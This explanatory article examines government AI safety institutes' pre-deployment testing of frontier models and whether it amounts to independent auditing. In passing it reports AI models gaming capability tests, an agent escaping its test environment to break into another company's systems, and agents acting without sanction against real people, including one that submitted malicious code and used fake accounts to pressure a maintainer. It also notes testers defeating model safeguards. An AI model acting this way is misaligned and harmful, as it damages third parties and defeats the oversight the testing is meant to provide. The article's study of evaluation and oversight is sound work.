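# Government AI Safety Institutes as Pre-Deployment Testers, and Whether Their Testing Counts as Independent Auditing

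## How governments gained voluntary access to AI models before release

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test the most capable AI models and study their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two around an international summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The institutes check, for example, whether a model can help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon, often before the model is released to the public. Companies take part voluntarily, but British ministers have described the arrangement as independent evaluation, which suggests something close to an audit. An audit is a systematic examination, by a qualified party, of an organisation's systems, records and practices to establish whether its claims are true or whether it meets a standard. How well the institutes' work fits that description depends first on how they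 get access to the models.

The British body (UK AISI) launched as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American one, part of the Commerce Department, began as the AI Safety Institute (US AISI). It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. The last name was in use by 8 November 2026, when PBS News published *AP sources* (2026), a report on the center's staff.

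Frontier AI means general-purpose models at or near the highest capability at a given time. An evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it. Some evaluations test safeguards, the measures a company adds so that a model refuses or blocks harmful requests. In these evaluations, testers search for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get round the safeguards. Pre-deployment access is a company's permission for an outside body to use a model before its public release. In the United States, that permission rests on memoranda of understanding (MOUs), which are written agreements that set out cooperation but are not legally binding.

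### What the companies promised in 2023

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, made the first public claim to voluntary pre-release access to AI models on 12 June 2023. In *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023), he announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". Early access presumably means access before release, but a company could meet this commitment by giving "priority" access to a model already on sale. Sunak named no models or dates. A week later, The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted that it was still unclear what the companies had pledged to share. The article also carried a warning that, without a legal framework, the companies could influence how the government approached the safety of their products.

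The government's testers were at that point working in a £100 million taskforce. On 2 November, the last day of the Bletchley summit, ministers made the taskforce permanent as UK AISI, and the technology entrepreneur Ian Hogarth stayed on as chair. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the institute's first task was to set up the processes and systems to test new models before they launched. In statements published with the announcement, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and others welcomed the institute and looked forward to working with it, but none promised it access to a model. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported at the time that UK AISI would not designate any system "safe" and would not be responsible for release decisions.

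That afternoon ten countries, the European Union and a group of AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI, held a session on safety testing. Most of the later argument is about the resulting text, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), which is a statement by the summit's chair and not a signed agreement. In it the governments "recognise their increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken". They say that models should be tested both before and after deployment, and they plan to invest in testing capacity and share results where they safely can. The companies join the governments in recognising the importance of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models, but developers' only testing duty under the text is to devise and conduct safety tests themselves. No company commits to handing over a model, so the text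 does not specify how early, for how long or with what depth of access an outside body might test one.

The wording also says that the governments' role covers frontier models "developed within their countries", a detail that got little attention in 2023 but has mattered a good deal since. Taken literally, it assigns the models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to the United States, and only those of Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, to Britain. The text adds that governments of countries where a model is deployed keep their responsibility to protect their citizens against critical risks. That clause gives Britain a basis, though a weaker one, for asking to see an American model before its release.

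Ministers described the outcome in stronger terms. In the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, Sunak called it a "historic agreement" under which governments and companies would test models together before and after release. UKTN (2023) reported that he also claimed the companies at the summit had granted Britain "privileged access" to their technology, but its reporter could not tell whether the plan was voluntary or binding. Infosecurity Magazine reported that eight firms had agreed to "deepen" the access they gave to future models. By 9 November, in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the government welcomed "commitments from companies in attendance" to work with the institute to allow pre-deployment testing, and told members that the companies had agreed to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of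 their next models. The government was now describing as commitments what had been, a week earlier, a shared recognition that testing was important, and ministers pointed to no text in which a company had made such a commitment.

### The dispute over whether they broke it

In April 2024 Politico reported that the arrangement had largely failed. According to a newsletter summary of the story by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, only Google DeepMind had shared its models with UK AISI before deployment, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful publicly available language model, without allowing time for a British test. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Meta's spokesperson argued that an American company should only have to comply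 with American regulations, which is close to the division of labour in the Bletchley text. People at other labs said testing risked leaking intellectual property and slowing releases.

The newsletter called the reporting a strong signal that companies would not keep safety commitments that conflicted with their business interests, and argued that such commitments should be written into law. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* cited the reporting as evidence that voluntary agreements were beginning to break down.

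The story drew two quite different replies, one of which disputed the facts. In an online discussion, a commenter said that unnamed people at UK AISI and at one of the companies had called the report badly wrong. They reportedly said that Google DeepMind was not the only lab sharing models early, and that secrecy about unreleased models kept anyone from saying more. This anonymous hearsay deserves little weight by itself, but it is consistent with a later post in which UK AISI, not yet renamed the AI Security Institute, listed "several pre-deployment tests" among its work since November 2023. The post does not specify how many of those tests came before April 2024 or whose models they covered.

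The other reply disputed that the labs had made the promise. Some readers of the newsletter could find no good source for any commitment, and one suspected that the supposed agreement was only the Bletchley testing session. The writer of a longer response, which went through Sunak's speech and the government's press release, thought that some verbal or handshake agreement had probably existed and that the labs had violated its spirit, but that it would be wrong to accuse them of violating specific written commitments. The writer's best evidence was that the companies had not denied making an agreement when Politico asked them.

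The documents don't support much more than that middle position. Nobody has produced a written promise, so the accusation that one was broken fails. But ministers clearly told Parliament that they had commitments. They may well have been referring to an oral assurance, but without its terms no outsider can judge whether the release of Claude 3 breached it. UK AISI was careful in its own wording that year. Its *Fourth progress report* says the companies at Bletchley had "agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations", which the published text supports.

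### The American agreements

The American institute arranged access more formally. It grew out of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and sat inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement science. On 29 August 2024 it announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes each as establishing a framework for the institute to receive access to "major new models" before and after their public release. The agreements also covered joint research on how to evaluate capabilities and risks and how to reduce those risks.

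Under the agreements, US AISI planned to send the companies feedback on possible safety improvements "in close collaboration" with UK AISI. The two institutes already had a partnership under which they would test models jointly and share access to them, according to the AI Security Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. They published joint tests of one model from each company before the end of 2024.

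These MOUs went further than Bletchley because each company signed an arrangement that expressly covered access before release. It is hard to say how much each company agreed to, because the texts were not made public. When Nextgov/FCW asked for them for its article *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing*, a NIST spokesperson declined to share them because of "commercial sensitivities". Outsiders therefore could not check which models counted as major, how long before release the testers would get them, or what control the company kept over the results. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the agreement and said it was important for such testing to happen "at a national level". Meta had voiced a similar preference that spring for its home government over a foreign one.

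The agreements outlasted the administration that made them. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The department had also renegotiated its MOUs with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Commerce secretary's directives and President Trump's AI action plan. CAISI now had agreements with all five companies that allowed it to evaluate models before release, assess them afterwards and do related research. The announcement came one day after reports that the administration was considering executive action that might include pre-clearance of new models. A company may find a voluntary test easier to accept when a compulsory one is under discussion.

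In June 2026 Trump directed his staff to write separate tests of how well the most advanced American models could hack. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported on 3 August that the details were final. In the preceding days Anthropic had disclosed that some of its models hacked into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests, and OpenAI had reported that one of its AI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Like the 2024 MOUs, the framework was voluntary, but it was narrower, covering cybersecurity rather than a range of risks. It was also no easier to inspect than the MOUs. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported on 4 August that the White House had not disclosed the document, the metrics, or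 when companies would start using it.

### How Britain lost its early access, and got it back

By the summer of 2026, UK AISI seemed to have overcome the difficulties it had in 2024. CEPA reported in *Britain sets AI safety standards* that OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all recently shared frontier models with UK AISI for evaluation before deployment. But all four companies are American or American-owned.

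Earlier in the year, the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, and in June White House officials said there was "zero chance" of an exemption for Britain, according to Koopman (2026), in *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. On 24 September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, the part of the White House that handles cybersecurity policy, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day, as Stan (2026) noted in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. A senior American official justified the request by saying that the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners saw the models, and that "they're American companies".

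Koopman (2026) reported in *White House tells AI giants to hold models back* that Anthropic had not given UK AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model. The company said publicly that only a set of US organisations had access at first and that it was working with the US government to expand access. That explanation is consistent with compliance but does not prove it, and Anthropic declined to comment to Politico. Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, acknowledged the lack of access but pointed out that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The American official said the policy was for the US to review "every new frontier model" first. Both accounts can be true if American testers finished with Astra before the British ones began.

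Although the request on its face only placed Britain second in line for access, being second can mean getting no pre-deployment test at all. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) understood the request to cover Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies had launched on 22 September. If the companies did withhold those models, UK AISI had already lost its chance to examine them before public release by the time the story was published.

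The White House reversed the decision within three weeks, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October. The Straits Times carried a Reuters account of that report in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which said that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately responded to requests for comment. Citing The Telegraph, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reported that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change behind the scenes. Butcher called the September request an order, but most other reports said the White House had asked. Either way, the reversal gave the companies permission to share their models with UK AISI, and they remained free to decline.

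### What "voluntary" means

Frontier AI companies take part in government testing voluntarily and can withdraw at any stage. A company can refuse a test, as Meta defended doing in 2024, or release a model before the testers have seen it, as Politico reported of Anthropic and Claude 3. It can also leave an MOU without breaking the law. The institutes have no comparable power. UK AISI cannot demand access to a model, and on the day it opened it disclaimed any say over releases. It can offer expertise that companies may find useful and a relationship they may not want to spoil. This has secured a good deal of access, but it gives the testers little leverage when a company is in a hurry.

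The events of September 2026 involved a party that the Bletchley text hardly provides for, a government that is neither the tester nor the developer. Such a government can interrupt a test by asking the developer to wait, and the developer has strong reasons to agree if it operates from that country. UK AISI could do nothing about this directly and regained access through diplomacy.

On the day of the Bletchley statement, the Labour Party, then in opposition, said it would require companies to submit new models for independent safety tests before release. Labour took office in July 2024, but more than two years later companies were still submitting models to UK AISI voluntarily. A British law could make some of this testing mandatory, but it would give Britain limited leverage over a model that its American developer had not yet offered to anyone there.

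Britain's AI Security Institute lists on its website the resources it needs to move fast, including £66 million a year, priority use of more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing, and pre-deployment access to leading AI models. The government can guarantee the money and the computing, but access to the models depends on developers agreeing to provide it.

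## What the published pre-deployment tests measured and found

The American MOUs soon led to two joint tests that outsiders can examine in detail. US AISI and UK AISI tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. They published the Sonnet results on 19 November, four weeks after the model's release, and the o1 results on 18 December, 13 days after. Both companies saw the initial findings before release. Newer models have long since surpassed these two, so the scores are out of date, but the reports still show how a government test works and how strong a conclusion its results can support.

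### How the institutes ran the tests

Although the tests were called joint, each institute ran its own, and the two worked together on methods and on interpreting the results. The Sonnet tests covered biology, cyber, software and AI development, and safeguards. The o1 tests covered the same areas except safeguards.

In many of the tasks, the model worked as an agent, taking a series of actions with software tools. The testers sent it a description of the task and the available tools, such as a command line or a file editor. The model proposed an action, the testers' software ran it inside an isolated virtual computer, and the software sent back the result with a record of everything so far. This repeated until the model finished or ran out of steps.

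US AISI and UK AISI had access to Sonnet for a limited period, according to their technical report. Staff began with a development set, a batch of practice tasks separate from the real test, and read through the results for faults that were holding the model back. They fixed the prompts and tools, ran the full test, then reviewed the results and wrote them up. In the o1 test, some faults remained after the first full run, so staff went back to the development set, made more repairs and ran everything again (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

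These repairs matter because a model can fail a hacking task for a reason that would not stop a real attacker for long, such as a badly worded prompt. Testers practise on separate tasks to avoid tuning their set-up to the test, which would inflate the scores, as UK AISI noted in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. The separation was not perfect, because UK AISI corrected a few severe errors in its cyber set-up, including one that made a tool time out, after it had run the full test on Sonnet.

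### What the models could do

The cyber tests used "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a target system and find a hidden string of text. US AISI took 40 from public competitions for professionals. It gave each model ten attempts at each challenge, with up to 100 messages per attempt, and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. UK AISI used 47 challenges, 32 of them private, and had experts rate their difficulty. Its "technical non-expert" level means someone like a software engineer with little knowledge of security, and its "apprentice" level means someone with one to three years of professional security experience.

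For software and AI development, US AISI asked the models to improve the quality or speed of other machine-learning models. It scored them on a scale where 0% is the starting point and 100% is generally the best result a human has achieved. UK AISI set its own software engineering and general reasoning tasks. The table gives each model's score beside the score of the best existing model the institutes ran for comparison.

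| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cyber challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Cyber, technical non-expert level (UK) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Cyber, apprentice level (UK) | 36% | 29% | 46% | 46% |
| Machine-learning improvement (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
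| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The same reports give conflicting values for two of these figures. The o1 report also gives 36% for o1 at apprentice level, but that level had 13 tasks, and no whole number of tasks out of 13 comes to 36%, while six out of 13 is 46%. The Sonnet report's summary gives the best comparison model 48% on machine-learning improvement, but its detailed results give 46%.

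Neither model was very good at hacking in absolute terms. No model in either report solved a public challenge that had taken the first human team longer than 75 minutes. UK AISI also tried helping Sonnet with some of the tasks it had failed. On one apprentice-level task, Sonnet could not produce a working attack even after staff gave it the correct strategy and a partly written program.

In biology, US AISI used multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public collection about practical laboratory research, and compared the models with PhD-level experts. Sonnet scored well below the experts on questions about cloning, laboratory protocols and scientific figures, and about the same as them on data tables. With software tools, it scored slightly above them on DNA and protein sequences. o1 scored below the experts on everything except tables, although it matched them on cloning when US AISI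 took its most frequent answer over 20 tries. US AISI also rewrote 200 of the sequence questions so that o1 had to supply the answer itself. o1 generally did worse on these, so the multiple-choice format had probably inflated its scores. All these questions concerned ordinary research skills, and US AISI said it was still uncertain how o1's scores translated into real-world risk.

The safeguards results were the clearest. *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a summary for general readers by US AISI and UK AISI, reports that both institutes could get round the safeguards they tested, as researchers had already done with other companies' models. The UK government (2025) has said in general terms that UK AISI helps companies identify and fix vulnerabilities before their systems are widely used.

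### How much weight the scores can bear

Sonnet solved 13 of the 40 public challenges (32.5%) and the comparison model solved 14 (35%), a difference of one challenge.

The institutes express this kind of uncertainty as a standard error, which estimates how far a score would typically move if the testers had picked a different set of similar tasks. For tasks that a model either solves or fails, the standard error is roughly the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share solved and n is the number of tasks. With p = 0.325 and n = 40, it is 0.074, or about 7 percentage points. The two models' scores differ by 2.5 points, so the result gives no reason to think either was better. The difference between 36% and 29% in the UK apprentice figures is equally weak evidence, since it reflects five tasks solved rather than four.

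o1's lead is more interesting. It solved 18 challenges against 14, and the report gives standard errors of 8.0 and 7.6 points for the two scores. If the scores came from unrelated sets of tasks, the standard error of the difference would be about 11 points (the square root of 8.0² + 7.6²), and a 10-point lead would be well within the noise. But the models attempted the same 40 challenges, and o1 solved every one that any comparison model had solved. It therefore gained four on its nearest rivals and lost none. A task-by-task calculation brings the standard error of the difference down to about 5 points, half the size of the lead. That is decent evidence of a real improvement, though possibly a narrow one. Three of o1's solutions were beyond every comparison model, and all three were in cryptography.

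The two reports can also be checked against each other because the upgraded Sonnet appears in both, as the subject in November and as a comparison model in December. Its score rose from 32.5% to 35% on the public cyber challenges and from 36% to 46% on UK AISI's apprentice-level cyber tasks, but fell from 57% to 49% on machine-learning improvement. The institutes did not explain these changes. Each cyber increase probably reflects one extra task solved, which could easily happen by chance because a model's output varies from run to run. UK AISI's set of apprentice tasks had also shrunk from 14 to 13.

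The drop in machine learning is harder to attribute to chance alone. US AISI changed the rules between the two tests, giving each model five attempts of up to 60 messages in November and ten attempts of up to 100 messages in December, with a two-hour cap on the time its tools could run. The December average also covers eight tasks rather than nine, but the missing task cannot explain the drop because Sonnet's November average would have been slightly higher without it.

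The upgraded Sonnet itself may also have changed, since the November test used a pre-release version. The older version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet makes a cleaner comparison because it had been on sale since June and was the same model in both tests. Its score fell from 46% to 30%, a larger drop than the upgraded Sonnet's lead over it in November. Comparisons within one report are therefore much safer than comparisons between reports, though the institutes warned that even within a report their set-up might suit some models better than others.

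### What the institutes said they had not shown

Both reports carry a disclaimer that readers should not take the results as an indication of whether a model is "safe or appropriate for release". The institutes called their findings preliminary and said that estimating risk would require considering many factors they had not covered.

Time constrained the tests, though the institutes did not say how long they had with either model. UK AISI had estimated in October 2024 that a light, automated round of tests takes one to two weeks, including the write-up, and that the most thorough kind takes several weeks. The institutes expected real users, with more time, to find ways of getting better performance out of both models, and UK AISI wrote that it could not assess the upper limit of o1's abilities. The institutes also spent far less on each task than a human doing the same work would have cost,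 so their scores may understate what a determined user could achieve.

Another problem with the o1 test was that OpenAI supplied an early version that had trouble calling tools and formatting its output and lacked some of the mitigations planned for the public release. The testers worked around the faults but probably did not remove them all. On one group of tasks, in which the model has to notice when a tool is faulty, o1 succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 73% for the older o1-preview. The finished model might well have scored differently.

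UK AISI also said in both reports that it was not publishing its biology findings. There may be good security reasons for this, but it leaves the public record on biology, one of the most serious areas of risk, consisting of one institute's multiple-choice tests.

### How testing had changed by 2026

By December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years. It also continued to work with its American counterpart, CAISI, and in July 2026 the two published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's cyber capabilities, which they found trailed those of the leading American models whose weights are not public. UK AISI's collection of capture-the-flag tasks grew to 95 across four levels of difficulty, according to the AI news site The Decoder, and models' abilities kept catching up with the difficulty of the tasks.

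UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Anthropic's model succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Because these tasks test skills in isolation, UK AISI had also built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an attacker has to work through from start to finish. The Last Ones, one of these ranges, has 32 steps, and UK AISI estimated that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and averaged 22 steps. The range had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so UK AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended system.

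It is unclear whether this was a pre-deployment test. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and UK AISI published its results later that month without dating the tests. Anthropic also considered the model too powerful for general release, as Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. By mid-May UK AISI had tested a newer version, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and solved a second range that no earlier model had solved.

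UK AISI has also begun testing whether models would do harm that nobody asked for. In the 2024 cyber tests, staff instructed the models to attack. On 27 April 2026, UK AISI published an update on how it tests whether recent frontier models would sabotage AI safety research without being told to. The word "recent" in the announcement leaves it unclear whether the models were already on sale. At least one earlier test of this general kind took place before release. The alignment evaluations that UK AISI described in November 2025, which check whether a model behaves as people intend, included a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5.

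Such behaviour has since complicated the capability tests. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that reaches the flag by a shortcut may look like a better hacker than it is. UK AISI also disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test.

The most striking result came on 1 December, in UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is the institute's hardest cyber range. It has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers planted no route in. It took five months to build, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished.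 The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off during the tests, so the results do not show what an ordinary user could do with either model. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start and that no security team was watching the simulated network.

UK AISI ran its GPT-6.2 Astra tests between 10 and 13 November, on a version that OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI launched the model within days, and the results came out about two weeks after the launch. The timing for GPT-6 Astra is less certain. OpenAI released it on 3 September (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). UK AISI's director has said that his staff tested it before then, but that does not establish that they had already run it on Zero Energy.

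UK AISI said the Zero Energy results supported OpenAI's view that both models meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. In 2024, the institutes had compared models with one another and with human experts. This time, a government tester supported a company's specific claim about its own models.

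## What an audit requires, and how far government testing meets it

To count as an auditor of OpenAI, UK AISI would have to do much more than support one claim about a model's hacking ability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines several terms that people often use interchangeably. It uses "evaluation" in the broad sense given earlier. Verification means checking whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. An assessment is any activity that involves evaluation, verification or both.

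An audit is a narrower kind of assessment, the systematic examination described at the outset, meant to give other people assurance. For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues add that the auditor must be a third party with deep, secure access to non-public information.

By these definitions the institutes' tests are evaluations, and therefore assessments, but it is disputed whether any of them is also an audit. Brundage and colleagues cite the pre-deployment tests by UK AISI and CAISI as examples of "system evaluation" by public agencies, and list the institutes' pilots among promising developments. They also say that frontier AI auditing in their full sense did not yet exist at the end of 2025. They prefer that private organisations do most of it under government supervision, partly because they doubt that governments can recruit enough experts and keep pace with the technology. But their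 definition allows a public body to be the auditor.

### The four levels of assurance

Audits can be quick or exhaustive, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), graded by how much confidence an audit can give. At each higher level, auditors check more things themselves rather than taking them on trust.

An AAL-1 audit gives limited assurance about one system and typically takes a few weeks to a few months. The auditors' software sends the model prompts and receives its answers through an API, without access to the model's internal workings. The auditors can try several versions, read the model's written reasoning and switch safety filters on and off. The company also supplies some confidential information about the system, an organisation chart and written statements, including some about training. Auditors take these statements largely at face value. Auditors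 can catch dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal, or glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documents, but they cannot detect deliberate concealment.

At AAL-2, which gives moderate assurance, auditors spend months gathering their own evidence. They rerun a sample of the company's tests, read its release checklists and decision records, and interview staff in several departments. They also check that the deployed model is the one they examined. They still have to assume that their samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them.

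AAL-3 is a multiyear engagement with full access to the company's models and the authority to examine any area of concern. The auditors assume only that their monitoring tools work and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. AAL-4 is meant to withstand a well-resourced attempt to cheat, and could be used to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China. Brundage and colleagues guess, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year.

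The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It calls AAL-1 "the peak of current practices in AI" because few assessments reached even that level in 2025. Most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and assessments were usually one-off examinations of a model, with little attention to the company behind it.

One of the auditing paper's examples of an AAL-1 audit is a review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. METR reviewed *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. Three contributors to the auditing paper worked at METR, so the example calls for a little caution. The paper also concedes that some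 standards in other fields would not count work at this level as an audit.

AAL-3 and AAL-4 are out of reach mainly because the tools are not ready. To rule out secret large training runs, auditors need a reliable account of how a company used its computing hardware, which is technically difficult to produce. AAL-4 would also need chips that can prove what they ran and logs that nobody can alter undetected. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried software that lets a developer and an evaluator protect their secrets from each other during a test, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. The paper estimates that AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon, but calls both dates uncertain.

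### Whether a capability test checks a claim

The argument that government testing is not auditing assumes that an audit must check claims or practices against a standard, draw on deep access to non-public information, cover the organisation as well as the model, and end in a conclusion that others can rely on. If all four requirements are right, a test that fails any one of them is not an audit.

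The 2024 joint tests compared Sonnet and o1 with other models and with human experts. This showed roughly how capable the two models were, but the tests had no standard, meaning a level that either model had to meet or stay below.

Measuring a dangerous capability can still verify a company's claim, as UK AISI's Zero Energy results did for OpenAI's "Critical" rating of its Astra models. A threshold that OpenAI had written itself served as the standard. A successful jailbreak can refute a claim that safeguards work. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), UK AISI's testers got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, and the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested.

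So the premise does not exclude all government testing. But capability tests are much better at confirming danger than safety. If a model breaks into a network during a test, it clearly has that ability, but a model that fails might have succeeded with better prompts or more time. The claims that matter most to the public are often reassuring ones, such as that a model cannot help someone make a weapon, or that the company's precautions will work if it can. Checking one claim is also much less than a systematic examination of a company's safety claims.

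### How much the testers can see

The institutes often get privileged access to models before their public release. But The New York Times reported in May 2026 that UK AISI's researchers do not receive information about how companies train and create the leading models. The Ada Lovelace Institute had made a similar complaint two years earlier. It said testers usually just prompted a model through an API and could not examine its training data, which made it hard to tell whether the model had unforeseen dangerous capabilities.

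An AAL-1 audit does not require the training data either. If a few weeks with an API and adjustable safeguards are enough for an audit, the institutes may already be doing audits without calling them that. UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards off. Brundage and colleagues note that a few collaborations with government institutes have involved deeper access, including to models' reasoning and internal documents.

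METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 is a useful comparison because it was also short and took place before deployment. METR (2026) had API access for ten business days and could read the model's reasoning. It used its own tests as a supplement and relied mainly on other material, including Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic staff member.

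The institutes' technical work compares well with this and probably meets the AAL-1 description. The published 2024 tests include much less of the company information in that description, such as written statements about training or interviews about who makes decisions. The institutes may receive some of this information in confidence. But if UK AISI's researchers are told nothing about training, they lack something that even AAL-1, the lowest level, includes.

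### The company behind the model

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look beyond the model because a sound finding about one part of a company can mislead people about the whole, which they call an abstraction error. A developer runs many models at once, and the one it submits for testing may behave better than the others. The developer can also relax a filter or add a tool after the test. And anyone who steals a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, can run it without the safeguards the testers examined.

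Published government tests have mostly examined the model rather than the developer's internal practices. This is true even of UK AISI's inquiry into the incident during its cyber tests in July 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) examines why the model behaved as it did, and the institute also tightened the security of its test environment. An auditor would also want to know how Anthropic had decided that the model was ready for use. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assesses the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, shows that it is possible to examine a company's internal practices.

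A defender of the institutes can reply that if narrow scope counts against calling their work an audit, it should also cast doubt on calling AAL-1 one. AAL-1 also concerns a single system, and Brundage and colleagues accept that it provides relatively little information about the company as a whole. The two still differ, though less than critics suggest. An AAL-1 auditor examines how the company applied its processes to the system, whereas the 2024 joint tests covered the models' capabilities and, for Sonnet, safeguards, but not the decisions to release the models.

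### Whether others can rely on the result

The joint reports of 2024 disclaimed any judgement on safety or release. UK AISI had been even more guarded that May, when it described its results as a snapshot and declined to name publicly the models it had tested, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. A hospital choosing between AI products could do very little with results that don't name the models.

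An audit's conclusion can be cautiously worded, however. The paper's sample conclusion for an AAL-1 audit is that the auditors, in three weeks with API access, found no evidence that the system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. Much of what the institutes publish is at least as definite, and people rely on it. The New York Times reported that security experts widely cited UK AISI's findings on Mythos Preview. A frank disclaimer may be good practice, because financial auditors have long had trouble with the public reading a clean audit as a guarantee against fraud.

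Selective publication is harder to reconcile with auditing. UK AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies. Secrecy may well be right for findings about biological weapons, and Brundage and colleagues also allow auditors to publish redacted reports. But they want every report to state its scope, level of assurance, conclusions and reasoning in a standard structure. Unless the institutes publish something similar, outsiders cannot tell whether the published tests are typical of the unpublished ones.

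### Versions, uses and legal powers

In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, argued that UK AISI's approach was failing to provide appropriate assurance that AI systems were safe, whatever the tests were called. The institute drew on conversations with dozens of people who worked on AI evaluations or on safety in other industries.

One problem was that companies keep changing their products. Even small changes can alter a model's behaviour unpredictably or override its safety features, so a good result for one version may be weak evidence about the version people use. The institute warned of a "bait-and-switch", but a mismatch can also arise without intent to mislead, as with the early version of o1 that OpenAI supplied later that year. An AAL-2 audit would address such mismatches by comparing a statistical signature of the tested model with that of the deployed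 one.

The Ada Lovelace Institute also argued that safety depends on use. Drug regulators know fairly well how patients will take a new medicine, but developers can build a language model into almost any product, and testers learn little about each product by testing the model alone. This seriously limits the institutes' tests, but it also limits audits of AI developers. Brundage and colleagues accept that such audits need to be accompanied by separate assessments of how AI performs in particular high-risk settings.

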